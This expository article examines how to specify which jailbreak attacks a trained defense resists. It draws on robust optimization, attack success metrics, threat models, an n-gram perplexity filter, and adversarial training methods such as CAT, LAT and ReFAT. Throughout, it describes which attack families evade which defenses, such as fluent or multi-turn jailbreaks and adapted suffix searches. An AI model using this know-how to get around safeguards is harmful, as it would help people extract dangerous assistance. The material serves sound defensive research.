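# Specifying Which Attacks a Trained Jailbreak Defense Is Robust To

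## What does it mean to say a jailbreak defense is robust?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play. Others spread it over a long conversation, translate it into another language, or add a string of characters found by a computer search. Developers of jailbreak defenses usually report a single percentage, the share of test attacks that got through, and call the defense robust when it is low.

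"Robust" has an older and stricter meaning in mathematics. Robust optimization plans for the worst case within a stated set of conditions, so a decision is robust only to the conditions in that set, which must be specified first. Reporting a defense's robustness only as a percentage omits that set.

### Attacks, defenses and judges

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), treat a jailbreak as a transformation in which the attacker turns a harmful request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if the response to the new prompt serves the original request. A judge, which can be a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance. They give their judge the response and the original request but withhold the jailbreak prompt, because its disguise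 may hide what the attacker wanted.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in a test that the judge scores as successful. It has several versions. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes one that averages over all attempts, one that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts works, and one that counts it as broken if any of several variants of the attack works. On the same data, the last two cannot be lower than the average.

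A test also needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, what resources they have, and what counts as success. Xu and colleagues include attackers who see only the model's inputs and outputs and those who can inspect its parameters. They exclude anyone who can retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. A low attack success rate in their tests therefore doesn't show whether the defense would stop someone who downloads an open model and retrains it.

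Developers train defenses in a few main ways. In refusal training, they train the model itself to decline harmful requests, often using people's ratings of its answers. In adversarial training, they also generate attacks against the model during training so that it learns to resist them. Developers can also train a guard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads the prompt, the response or both, and blocks what it scores as harmful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trained its guards on artificial examples built from a written list of rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not instructions for making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

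Most large developers stack these layers because one may catch what another misses. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, found that training methods had improved over the year, but that attackers routinely came up with new attacks that worked on new models.

### A plan that holds for every value in a set

*Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2006) describes robust optimization as a way of handling data that are "uncertain-but-bounded". The planner knows limits within which the true values lie, but does not know the values themselves or assume probabilities for them. Those limits define the uncertainty set, the set of conditions under which a decision must work.

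A small example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Linear Optimization* shows the benefits and drawbacks of robustness. A drug company has $100,000 to spend in a month. It can extract its active agent from either of two raw materials, and material II is 0.05% cheaper per gram of agent than material I. If both contain exactly the expected amount of agent, the best plan is to buy only material II, for a profit of $8,820. But the agent content of material II can be off by 2% in either direction. When a delivery is 2% weak, the company makes 2% less of the drug, and its profit falls by about 21%, because the profit is the small difference between about $108,800 in sales and $100,000 in costs.

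Material I varies by only 0.5%. The robust version of the problem is to find the plan with the highest guaranteed profit for every strength within both margins. The solution is to buy only material I, which guarantees a profit of 8,295 dollars. The company gives up 525 dollars of profit on paper, about 6%, for this guarantee.

A delivery outside the margins can still push the profit below 8,295 dollars. If material I arrives 1% weak, for example, there is too little agent for the planned output. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list among the basic assumptions of the field that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when, the actual data is within the prespecified uncertainty set". They contrast this approach with stochastic optimization, which needs the true probability distribution of the data, or a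 good estimate of it.

The general problem has a compact form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in U}\ L(\theta, a)$$

For a given decision $\theta$, the inner maximum is the largest loss $L$ that any condition $a$ in the set $U$ can cause. The outer minimum selects the $\theta$ that makes this largest loss as small as possible. In the drug example, $\theta$ is the purchasing and production plan, $a$ is the actual strength of the materials, $U$ is the set of strengths within the two margins, and $L$ is the profit with its sign reversed.

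For a jailbreak defense, $\theta$ is the parameters of the model or its guard classifier, $a$ is an attack, and $L$ measures how badly the defended system fails under that attack. $U$ becomes the declared attack set, meaning the attacks that the defense's makers say it covers. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write adversarial training in nearly this form. For each training prompt, an inner step searches for the most damaging change within an allowed range, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Their loss is high when the model assigns high probability to a harmful answer and low probability to a refusal.

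The comparison with drugs is imperfect in two places. Simple arithmetic finds the worst case for a drug, since it lies at the end of the margin, but the inner search can miss the worst case for a neural network. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, points out that the usual search methods are good at finding damaging changes but don't guarantee that these are the worst ones. The effective attack set, meaning the attacks that a trained defense actually resists, can therefore differ from the declared one. Hu and colleagues note that adversarially trained models can still be jailbroken by merely putting a request in the past tense.

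The other difficulty is that a model can solve the problem perfectly by refusing everything. Xu and colleagues warn that a defense can score as robust by always producing safe-looking but useless outputs. Trainers therefore add a condition. For instance, Hu and colleagues penalize the model for departing from its earlier behavior on ordinary prompts. The harmless requests that a defended model refuses are the counterpart of the drug company's 525 dollars.

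### Four claims that sound alike

People who call a defense robust may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can give almost no support for another.

"No attack in $U$ succeeds" is the claim that the drug company can make about its margins. It covers every member of the set, so a single success refutes it. Failed attacks, however many, cannot establish it unless between them they exhaust $U$. What can establish it is a certificate, a proof that a defense holds for every attack in a precisely defined set. (Some certificates are weaker, and hold only with a stated probability.)

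"Attacks drawn from $P$ succeed at rate $p$" is a claim about an average. $P$ is the attack distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different attacks occur in a test or in use. A single successful attack does not refute the claim, because the claim allows a share $p$ of attacks to succeed. An ordinary ASR estimates $p$ for whatever mix of attacks the testers happened to run. Anthropic makes this kind of claim when it writes that its first guard classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Robey gives separate formulas for the average and the worst case, along with an intermediate requirement that a model withstand all but a small share of changes to an input.

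The claim "the rate stays below $r$ for every distribution near $P$" is still about averages, but it also covers changes in the mix of attacks. The distributions it covers form an ambiguity set. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang and Birrell (2026) train a model against the worst distribution in such a set around their training data.

"We tried and found none" reports the result of a search. Logically, it is the first claim with $U$ shrunk to the list of attacks that somebody tried. Its value as evidence depends on who searched, for how long, and for what. Anthropic's account of its second generation of guards, for example, is fairly exact on all three. People spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to break the system, and they found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works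 on most harmful requests in a domain, so finding none does not rule out many narrower successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, used a stricter test. An attack counted as universal only if it drew out answers to all eight target questions in about the detail that an unguarded model would give, so one that succeeded on only seven would not have refuted the claim.

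Such claims can also become outdated. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype of the first generation of classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak. When Anthropic ran a bug bounty inviting people to break that generation, participants found a universal jailbreak.

### One defense, several correct numbers

The claims can differ greatly. Suppose testers attack a defense with three families of jailbreaks, A, B and C.

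| Attack family | Share of the test | Success rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| B | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| C | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |

The average attack success rate is 5.1%, and the rate for the worst family is 40%. If the makers declare a set that contains only A and B, the worst family in that set succeeds 10% of the time. All three figures are correct and describe the same defense.

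The average depends heavily on the share of attacks from each family, which the testers choose. With equal shares, it would be 17.3%. Equal weights are common. For example, the headline score in *TERM* (2026), a defense paper from November, is the plain mean over seven attacks, with a language model as the judge. Real attackers have no reason to keep to either mix. An adaptive attacker, one who designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defense, would drop A and B and use C. Moving even ten percentage points of the attacks from A to C raises the average from 5.1% to 8.9%, so a claim of the third kind that covers every shift of that size could not state a ceiling below 8.9%. A search that finds no successful attack is even weaker evidence, since ten independent attempts from family A will all fail about 82% of the time.

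The 40% failure rate for family C is an average over many prompts, and the worst single prompt in the family may work every time. The worst-case failure rate is the highest failure rate over all attacks in a stated set, so it depends on what counts as one attack. It is 40% if each family counts as one attack, but could be as high as 100% if each prompt does. The claim "no attack in $U$ succeeds" is already false for family A, since 2% of its attacks get through. Testing only the best-performing version of an attack also doesn't show everything its family can do. In the two families that *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) covers, other settings of the same attack broke prompts that the most successful setting had missed. An attacker who can try A, B and C in turn on each request, and needs only one to work, will succeed on between 40% and 52% of requests, depending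 on how much the successes overlap.

Real test results look much like the invented ones. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attack methods on o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The average success rate was 16.8%, which put the model among the two most resistant of the ten they tested, but one method succeeded 68.5% of the time and two never did. They also placed a guard classifier called LlamaGuard around a small open model, Llama-3-8B. It stopped all the previously successful attacks from two of the methods and none from two others. These models are old, but the same pattern appears in *SoK* (2026), a separate survey on AI agents with the same short title. One defense in that survey cut the success rate of three attacks to 0%, which would have been a perfect score if only those three had been tested, but two other attacks still succeeded 66% and 46% of the time.

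Yet most of the field has measured only the success rate. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues compared, 20 assessed attacks this way.

This leaves three questions. The first is how to decide which texts belong to $U$, since the invented case took its families as given. The second is whether protection fades slowly or fails at once outside $U$, where attackers will look next. The third is which of the four kinds of claim is least likely to mislead people who have to rely on a defense.

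## How can a set of jailbreaks be defined?

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have a standard way to define $U$. The attacker receives a picture, say of a cat, and may change every pixel a little, for example by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale that runs to 255. The set around a picture $x$ is

$$C(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\|x'-x\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the limit. Researchers call this set a ball, because it contains everything within a fixed distance of a center.

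Any image in the ball around a photo of a cat differs so little from the photo that it still shows a cat, so any other label is an error, and a computer can count the errors without human judgment. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why image research needed a limit of this kind. Whether a label is wrong depends on the image, so an attacker who swaps the cat for a dog and gets the label "dog" hasn't caused an error. A harmful response from a language model, however, is a failure whatever the prompt was. A jailbreak therefore doesn't have to stay close to an original text or keep its meaning, which leaves no obvious center for a ball.

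$U$ could be all possible text. Rando and colleagues report a view that this makes jailbreaks conceptually simpler than image attacks, since the defender only has to prevent one kind of behavior, whatever the context. The set is easy to define but far too large to search. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ prompts of 20 tokens. The set also includes prompts that few people would call attacks, such as one where the user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user has gained nothing. Rando and colleagues find no agreed standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

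### What a definition has to fix

Defining a smaller set requires limiting the harmful goals, the input channels, the permitted changes to the text, the attacker's knowledge, the budget and the number of turns, and fixing the criterion for success. Leaving any of these open changes what a low success rate means.

The harmful goals matter because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out that some robustness benchmarks include requests for copyrighted text. Some models aren't trained to avoid reproducing such text and will reproduce it without any attack. An overall success rate that includes these requests therefore reflects both a model's weakness under attack and its developer's decision about what it should refuse.

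An attacker's text can reach the model through several input channels, including the user's message, an image, a web page that the model retrieves, and the output of a tool. A defense that checks only the user's message may not stop an instruction hidden in a retrieved page. If its makers don't name the channels it covers, readers may assume that it covers all of them.

The kind of claim a test can support depends partly on what the attacker knows, which may be only the model's inputs and outputs or may include its parameters and defenses. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a critique of image defenses, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can train on samples from it. A test against attackers who know nothing of the defense therefore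 supports a claim about an average over some distribution $P$. Adaptive attackers have no fixed $P$, since their attacks change when the defense does.

A defense that rarely fails on a single attempt can still be likely to fail against an attacker with a large budget of queries or money. Suppose each attempt at an attack has an independent 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who makes ten attempts has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has a 63% chance. The success rate per attempt is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how likely an attacker is to succeed unless the budget is also given.

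The number of turns matters because an attacker can split a request into messages that each look harmless. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defenses that inspect the input, including one that monitors a whole conversation. That monitor did not flag 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. Its original description didn't specify how to add up evidence over a conversation, so the auditors used a standard statistical rule, and a different rule might do better. Still, testing a defense only on single messages provides no evidence of how it handles conversations.

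The last item is what counts as a successful attack. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that inserts punctuation into prompts, using a judge model to score each response from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. With the defense in place, 26.9% of responses to malicious prompts scored 8 or more and 50.1% scored 2 or less, so the attack success rate is about 27% if success means a score of at least 8, and about 50% if it means any score above 2. The choice of measure can also determine whether a defense appears to help. RA-LLM, an older defense in the same tests, lowered the average score from 6.65 to 5.52 but raised the share of responses scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 52.7%.

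A stricter criterion would count only jailbreaks that produce answers useful to the attacker. Earlier studies found that complex jailbreaks make a model worse at the task, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large, developers could disregard many otherwise successful jailbreaks. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it by applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions from five benchmarks. For each jailbreak and benchmark, they kept the best result from ten prompting strategies, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%.

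Across all models, the tax was 21.8% on the benchmark that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% under a subset of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may therefore still impair long, complicated misuse. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a frontier model is safe. If the trend continues, a criterion that counts only competent answers will exclude fewer jailbreaks with each generation of models.

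### Five ways to limit the text

The permitted changes are the hardest item to specify, because they have to replace the norm ball. Researchers have tried or implied at least five kinds of limit on these changes.

| Limit | What the attacker may send | How to check whether a prompt is in the set | Examples left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix length | The harmful request plus up to $d$ extra tokens at the end | Count tokens | Role-play, rewording |
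| Edit distance | The request with up to $k$ characters or words changed | Count edits | Long fictional framings |
| Text likelihood | Any text whose word sequences are common enough | Compute a score | Strings of gibberish |
| Paraphrase | Any rewording that keeps the meaning | Ask a person or model | Requests split over several turns |
| Grammar of techniques | Any combination of listed techniques that the rules allow | Apply the rules | Techniques not on the list |

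The most clearly defined set is attacks that append a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. The Erase-and-Check defense deletes up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. For an attack in this set, one of these versions is the bare harmful request, so the defense detects such attacks at least as reliably as the filter detects bare requests. The guarantee doesn't cover role-play attacks, which have no suffix to delete. Pratap and colleagues tested the defense on jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent language and found exactly the same attack success rate at every deletion depth. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that many publicly circulating jailbreaks are outside the set the theorem covers.

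Edit distance works best where a small edit should leave the right answer unchanged. One defense in the audit, Self-Denoised Smoothing, has robustness proofs for classifying short texts when an attacker replaces a limited number of words, but its paper claims no such proof for jailbreaks. SmoothLLM instead makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote. This relies on a few changed characters being enough to break the attack, which suits strings found by computer search because they are fragile. Fluent jailbreaks survive the changes, and Pratap and colleagues found a case in which this kind of noise made attacks succeed more often.

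A paraphrase limit would cover some attacks that the first two miss, such as putting a request in the past tense or phrasing it politely. Schwinn and colleagues note that people found these weaknesses after automated attacks had missed them. But nobody has a formula for whether two prompts mean the same thing. Two testers who used different judges of meaning would get different sets, and they could disagree about whether the defense had claimed to cover a borderline prompt.

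A grammar would define a set of jailbreaks by listing techniques and giving rules for combining them. The survey *SoK* sorts attacks into seven types by their dominant mechanism, such as searching with the model's internal signals or building up over several turns, but it gives no rules for combining them. The collection that Zhu and colleagues used is closer to a grammar. Some of its jailbreaks use one mechanism and others combine several. Each is a fixed template, sometimes with a cipher, that a program can apply to any question.

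A set defined by a grammar is small if you count combinations of techniques. Seven techniques can be arranged in 259 sequences of up to three without repetition, which testers could work through. The set is much larger if you count prompts, since *SoK* lists several attack methods that can each produce more than 100 variants of a single request. A grammar also contains only techniques that somebody has already thought of.

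### The n-gram perplexity threat model

The remaining limit, text likelihood, has a full worked example in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025). Its threat model allows the attacker to send any text that could plausibly occur in ordinary writing or code, as measured by perplexity, a score that rises as a language model assigns the text lower probability. Earlier filters computed perplexity with a large neural model, but Boreiko and colleagues use counts of word pairs, so the score doesn't depend on the model under attack and anyone can see which pairs raised it.

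They counted pairs of neighboring tokens in about a trillion tokens of text, including web pages, books, Reddit posts and computer code. The estimated probability that token $w_n$ follows token $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

where $C$ is the number of times that the pair or the single token occurs. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, is

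$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

If every pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. The attack set is then

$$U=\{x : \mathrm{PPL}(s) < 38{,}276 \ \text{ for every 8-token window } s \text{ of } x\}$$

Boreiko and colleagues scored ten million windows of natural text held out from the counts, and set the threshold so that 99.9% of them passed. About the same share of prompts passed in a separate collection of chatbot instructions. They chose pairs and eight-token windows because this combination was best at rejecting suffixes produced by a computer search. The threshold is lenient enough that a window with six pairs at 1 in 1,000 and one at 1 in a billion passes easily, with a score of about 7,200. A prompt therefore falls outside the set only when several rare pairs occur close together.

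The team then compared five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, search for strings of tokens that make the model more likely to comply, and these strings often look like gibberish. The other three produce more fluent text. The team ran each attack in its original form and in a version that kept only candidates that passed the filter.

| Attack | Success rate, no filter | Original attack, with filter | Adapted attack, with filter |
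|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | Near zero | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | Near zero | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | Little change | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | Little change | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | Little change | 10% |

With the filter on, the original PRS and GCG fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Someone who stopped there would conclude that the filter had dealt with the strongest attacks and that fluent ones were now the main danger. The adapted versions restore the original order. Defining the set precisely didn't produce the right answer until someone searched inside it for the strongest attacks. (The rates also depend on the judge, which missed 18% of the jailbreaks that human graders identified in a sample of 2,000 responses.)

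A stricter threshold shrinks the set of jailbreaks but also blocks more natural text. In a smaller test on Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded about 25% of the time when the threshold let through only 95% of natural text. With the standard threshold, it succeeded on 63% of the full set of requests.

Boreiko and colleagues also compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own perplexity. Adapted PRS attacks beat both filters 62% of the time, but typically needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second. A tester whose compute budget fell between the two amounts would have rated the second filter as safer, which Boreiko and colleagues call a false sense of security. That description is right for a claim that sets no compute limit, but the extra computation is a real obstacle to an attacker who lacks the resources for it.

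The threat model covers one message and one reply, not longer conversations. The attacker may inspect the target model but may not write the start of its answer, remove the developer's standing safety instructions, or change the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the model's. In practice, the filter also excludes much ordinary writing in some languages. When the team translated the 300 requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of them in English and none in Chinese, but 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish. The 99.9% figure holds for the mix of text used for the counts, and a provider who used this filter in Finland would block most of its customers' requests.

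### How defense papers state their scope

Three papers from 2026 show how differently authors handle these choices.

Reš and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the defense. A "defense-unaware" attacker writes jailbreaks for the undefended model. A "defense-aware" attacker knows that some defense is rewriting prompts but not how, and a "rule-aware" attacker knows the exact rule and can optimize against it. They tested only the defense-unaware attacker, on 33 open models with 22 types of attack, and claim no robustness against the rule-aware one. They also warn that the attack that best resisted their defense, a random search, belongs to the family an adaptive attacker would be most likely to use.

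The defense applies the same fixed rule to every prompt, and the paper includes a diagram of that rule. Anyone who deploys the defense should therefore expect some attackers to know the rule. The measured results cover only attackers who don't know it, so the paper's claim is narrow.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, draw their boundary by channel. Their defense summarizes a request in a structured form, rebuilds the request from the summary, and checks whether anything important went missing. It covers text that a user types directly to a model. They exclude attacks through images and other media, tampering with training data, and instructions planted in retrieved documents, tools or agent environments. They also write the attacker's aim as a formula:

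$$\sup_{Q} \Pr\big[\mathrm{DEF}(Q)=\text{Pass} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{JUDGE}(R)=\text{True}\big]$$

Here $Q$ is a prompt, $R$ is the model's response, and $\sup$ is the highest value any prompt can reach or approach. The attacker wants the prompt most likely to both get past the defense and elicit a harmful response.

Since $Q$ can be any text, the formula describes a worst-case failure rate over an enormous set, while the headline results are averages over benchmark prompts. The defense cut the attack success rate from 29.3% to 10.0% on one benchmark and from 15.2% to 0.1% on another. The worst case is at least 10.0% and could be far higher. Yin and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which get closer to the worst case but still try only some prompts. Their scope statement lists its exclusions clearly, but a reader could mistake the reported averages for worst-case rates.

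Pratap and colleagues identified the condition that each of six defenses depends on, whether or not it had been stated. They predicted what the data should look like if jailbreaks violated each condition, then checked the predictions on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. A perplexity filter, for example, works only if attacks are less predictable to a language model than normal text. The fluent prompts were not, and the filter caught none of them in 3,000 trials.

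Some of these conditions were already public. The perplexity filter was proposed only for statistically unusual strings, and Erase-and-Check states its suffix limit in its theorem. For those two, the audit measures how much the declared set leaves out. Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites a prompt in several ways and takes a vote, had only good test results and an unwritten assumption that rewording breaks an attack. The audit adds more here, because users had no stated limit to check. The audit's attackers don't know which defense they face, so the failures it finds are convincing, but a defense that passed would still need a test against adaptive attackers.

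### Should researchers study sets that attackers ignore?

Schwinn et al. and Rando et al. want more research on small, formal problems, and they base their case on the history of image defenses. Schwinn et al. report that adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defenses, even though researchers agreed on the ball of allowed perturbations and could count errors automatically. Jailbreak research has vaguer goals, weaker automated attacks and judges that make mistakes, so they expect its errors to be harder to find.

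Schwinn and colleagues suggest replacing "harmful" with something that a program can check. Testers could try to make a model use slurs, which are easier to detect than harm in general. Or a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. In that case the testers know that a successful prompt exists, which they can't know when testing for real harms. If an attack method fails to find it, the method is weak, and its failure against other defenses is poor evidence that they are secure. Rando and colleagues add that if researchers can't make progress on carefully scoped problems, they have little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

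Gilmer and colleagues had made the opposite complaint about the ball itself. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make changes no human could notice, and found no convincing case. Knocking over a stop sign or putting a bag on it is easier than altering it subtly to fool a self-driving car, a favorite example in the field. Spammers likewise write whatever gets the advertisement through the filter, rather than starting from a random email and changing it slightly.

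Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defense can work inside the ball and fail outside it. They tested the leading defense for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken inside the ball despite many attempts. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the defense failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image was often enough, and finding one that worked typically took six attempts. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, had helped introduce the ball as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, he and his coauthors had concluded that the solutions did not seem to carry over.

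The objection applies more strongly to jailbreaks, where no original text constrains the attacker. Schwinn and colleagues accept much of it, conceding that simple settings can create a false sense of security and that finding attacks such as the past-tense trick requires people to study the real problem directly. Gilmer and colleagues accept limited sets of attacks but reject limits that have no connection to what attackers do. They praise a spam filter designed to withstand one specific trick, deliberate misspelling, because spammers were using it at the time.

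The disagreement is therefore mostly about which conclusions a small set can support. Trying to extract a secret key from a model is a good test of search methods, but a model's success at withholding the key is almost no evidence that it would withhold help with chemical weapons. Rando and colleagues ask authors to say whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to understand the science, which would prevent some of the confusion.

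For a deployed defense, it also matters whether the system enforces the limit or only assumes that attackers will respect it. A provider can enforce some limits by blocking high-perplexity prompts, capping the length of a conversation and refusing images. It can also suspend accounts after repeated attempts, although attackers can open new ones. But it can't force attackers to use only suffixes, or only the techniques on a list.

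## Which attacks does adversarial training actually cover?

When a provider can't enforce a limit on attackers, the model itself has to withstand whatever they send. The program that generates attacks for adversarial training can change only certain things by certain amounts, so every training method trains against a specific set of attacks. Developers rarely state this set as a claim about the finished model, but readers can usually work it out from the training recipe.

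### One training step

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and CAT attacks these numbers instead of the words. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ that the attack is meant to produce, and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

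The inner search looks for a change $\delta$ to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the harmful answer given the changed embeddings. The gradient $\nabla$ shows whether raising or lowering each number in the embeddings would increase that probability, and the search moves every number by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. It repeats this step ten times, keeping the total change to each token within a radius $\epsilon$. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ between 5% and 10% of the average size of the model's embeddings.

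The outer step then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term falls when the model becomes more likely to refuse under attack, and the second falls when it becomes less likely to comply. The third, a utility term, falls when the model gives a good answer $y_u$ to an ordinary request $x_u$ with no attack applied.

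Suppose the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 0.1 and the harmful answer 0.5. (Real answers have many tokens and much smaller probabilities.) The first two terms add up to 1.61. If the update changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the sum falls to −2.77. Reducing the harmful answer's probability further, to 0.005, would lower the loss by another 2.3 but make little practical difference. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore put cut-offs on both terms, so that training doesn't keep making such changes.

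A small model called Gemma gained no robustness from practice at refusing when the training left out the inner attack, which searches for damaging changes.

### What each method attacks

In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) show that most adversarial training methods for language models fit this pattern and differ mainly in the set that the inner step searches.

R2D2, an early method from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), trained a model against suffixes of actual text generated with GCG, the token search from the earlier comparison of attacks. A full search took 20 minutes per attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, so R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually. Each of the 500 training updates drew eight attacks from the pool and ran five search steps on each. Every 50 updates, R2D2 reset a fifth of the pool. This training implicitly covers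 harmful requests followed by a suffix that the search can find. GCG succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the small model that had come closest to the most robust models. The gains were smaller against attacks that worked differently from GCG.

CAT replaced the suffixes with a ball around each token's embedding:

$$N_{\text{CAT}}(x)=\{x+\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i\}$$

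The reason was compute. CAT needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the model to generate one attack, while R2D2 needs 2,565 forward and five backward passes.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the model, to the activations, which are the numbers passed between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations at four layers spread through the network. Each layer had its own radius, and the attack could change activations only at the prompt's positions, not the answer's. They expected deeper layers to represent more abstract features, so that one change there could stand for many different wordings. That is plausible, but it is hard to check which wordings fall within the radii. A rewording usually has a different number of tokens from the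 original request, so there is no obvious way to measure how far it moves the activations.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, dropped the search altogether. Their method, ReFAT, takes the average activations for 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and subtracts one from the other. The result is a direction that roughly encodes how harmful a request looks to the model. Training removes this direction from the activations $h$ of harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse anyway:

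$$h' = h-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h$$

where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one. The team recomputes it every four training steps, because it moves as the model changes.

ReFAT's implied set is the attacks that work by hiding harmfulness along this one direction. Yu and colleagues have good evidence that many attacks do this. Four different attacks all shifted activations that way, and restoring the direction sharply reduced their success. The claim that removing the direction is close to the worst possible change is weaker, because they compared it with only 99 random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the few that matter. Some successful attacks also made the model answer in Italian or slang, whereas the direction was defined from plain English requests.

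Their tests also show that these methods cover different sets of attacks. When the testers removed the refusal direction, an undefended Llama 3 model complied with 53.3% of harmful requests, compared with 36.5% for the CAT version, 45.0% for LAT and 10.4% for ReFAT. CAT and LAT train on small changes in every direction, which gave limited protection against a large change in a single direction.

MixAT combines text with numbers. Dékány and colleagues first reworded each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searched an embedding ball around the reworded version:

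$$N_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{x'+\delta : x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

$R(x)$ is the set of rewordings. Half of the training batches used the plain request instead. In the team's measurements, combined attacks were further from the original request than either kind alone and generally closer to GCG's suffix attacks. This may be why training on combined attacks also helped against suffix attacks.

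Hu and colleagues describe circuit breakers, another method from 2024, as redirecting the internal states that accompany harmful content toward states that accompany refusal. The method has no inner search. Its design implies that it covers any prompt, however worded, that brings the model into states similar enough to those in its training data. No radius defines how similar the states must be, so only testing can find the boundary. On Llama 3, Hu and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 3% of requests, while up to 1,000 random changes to spelling, capitals and letter order succeeded on 56%.

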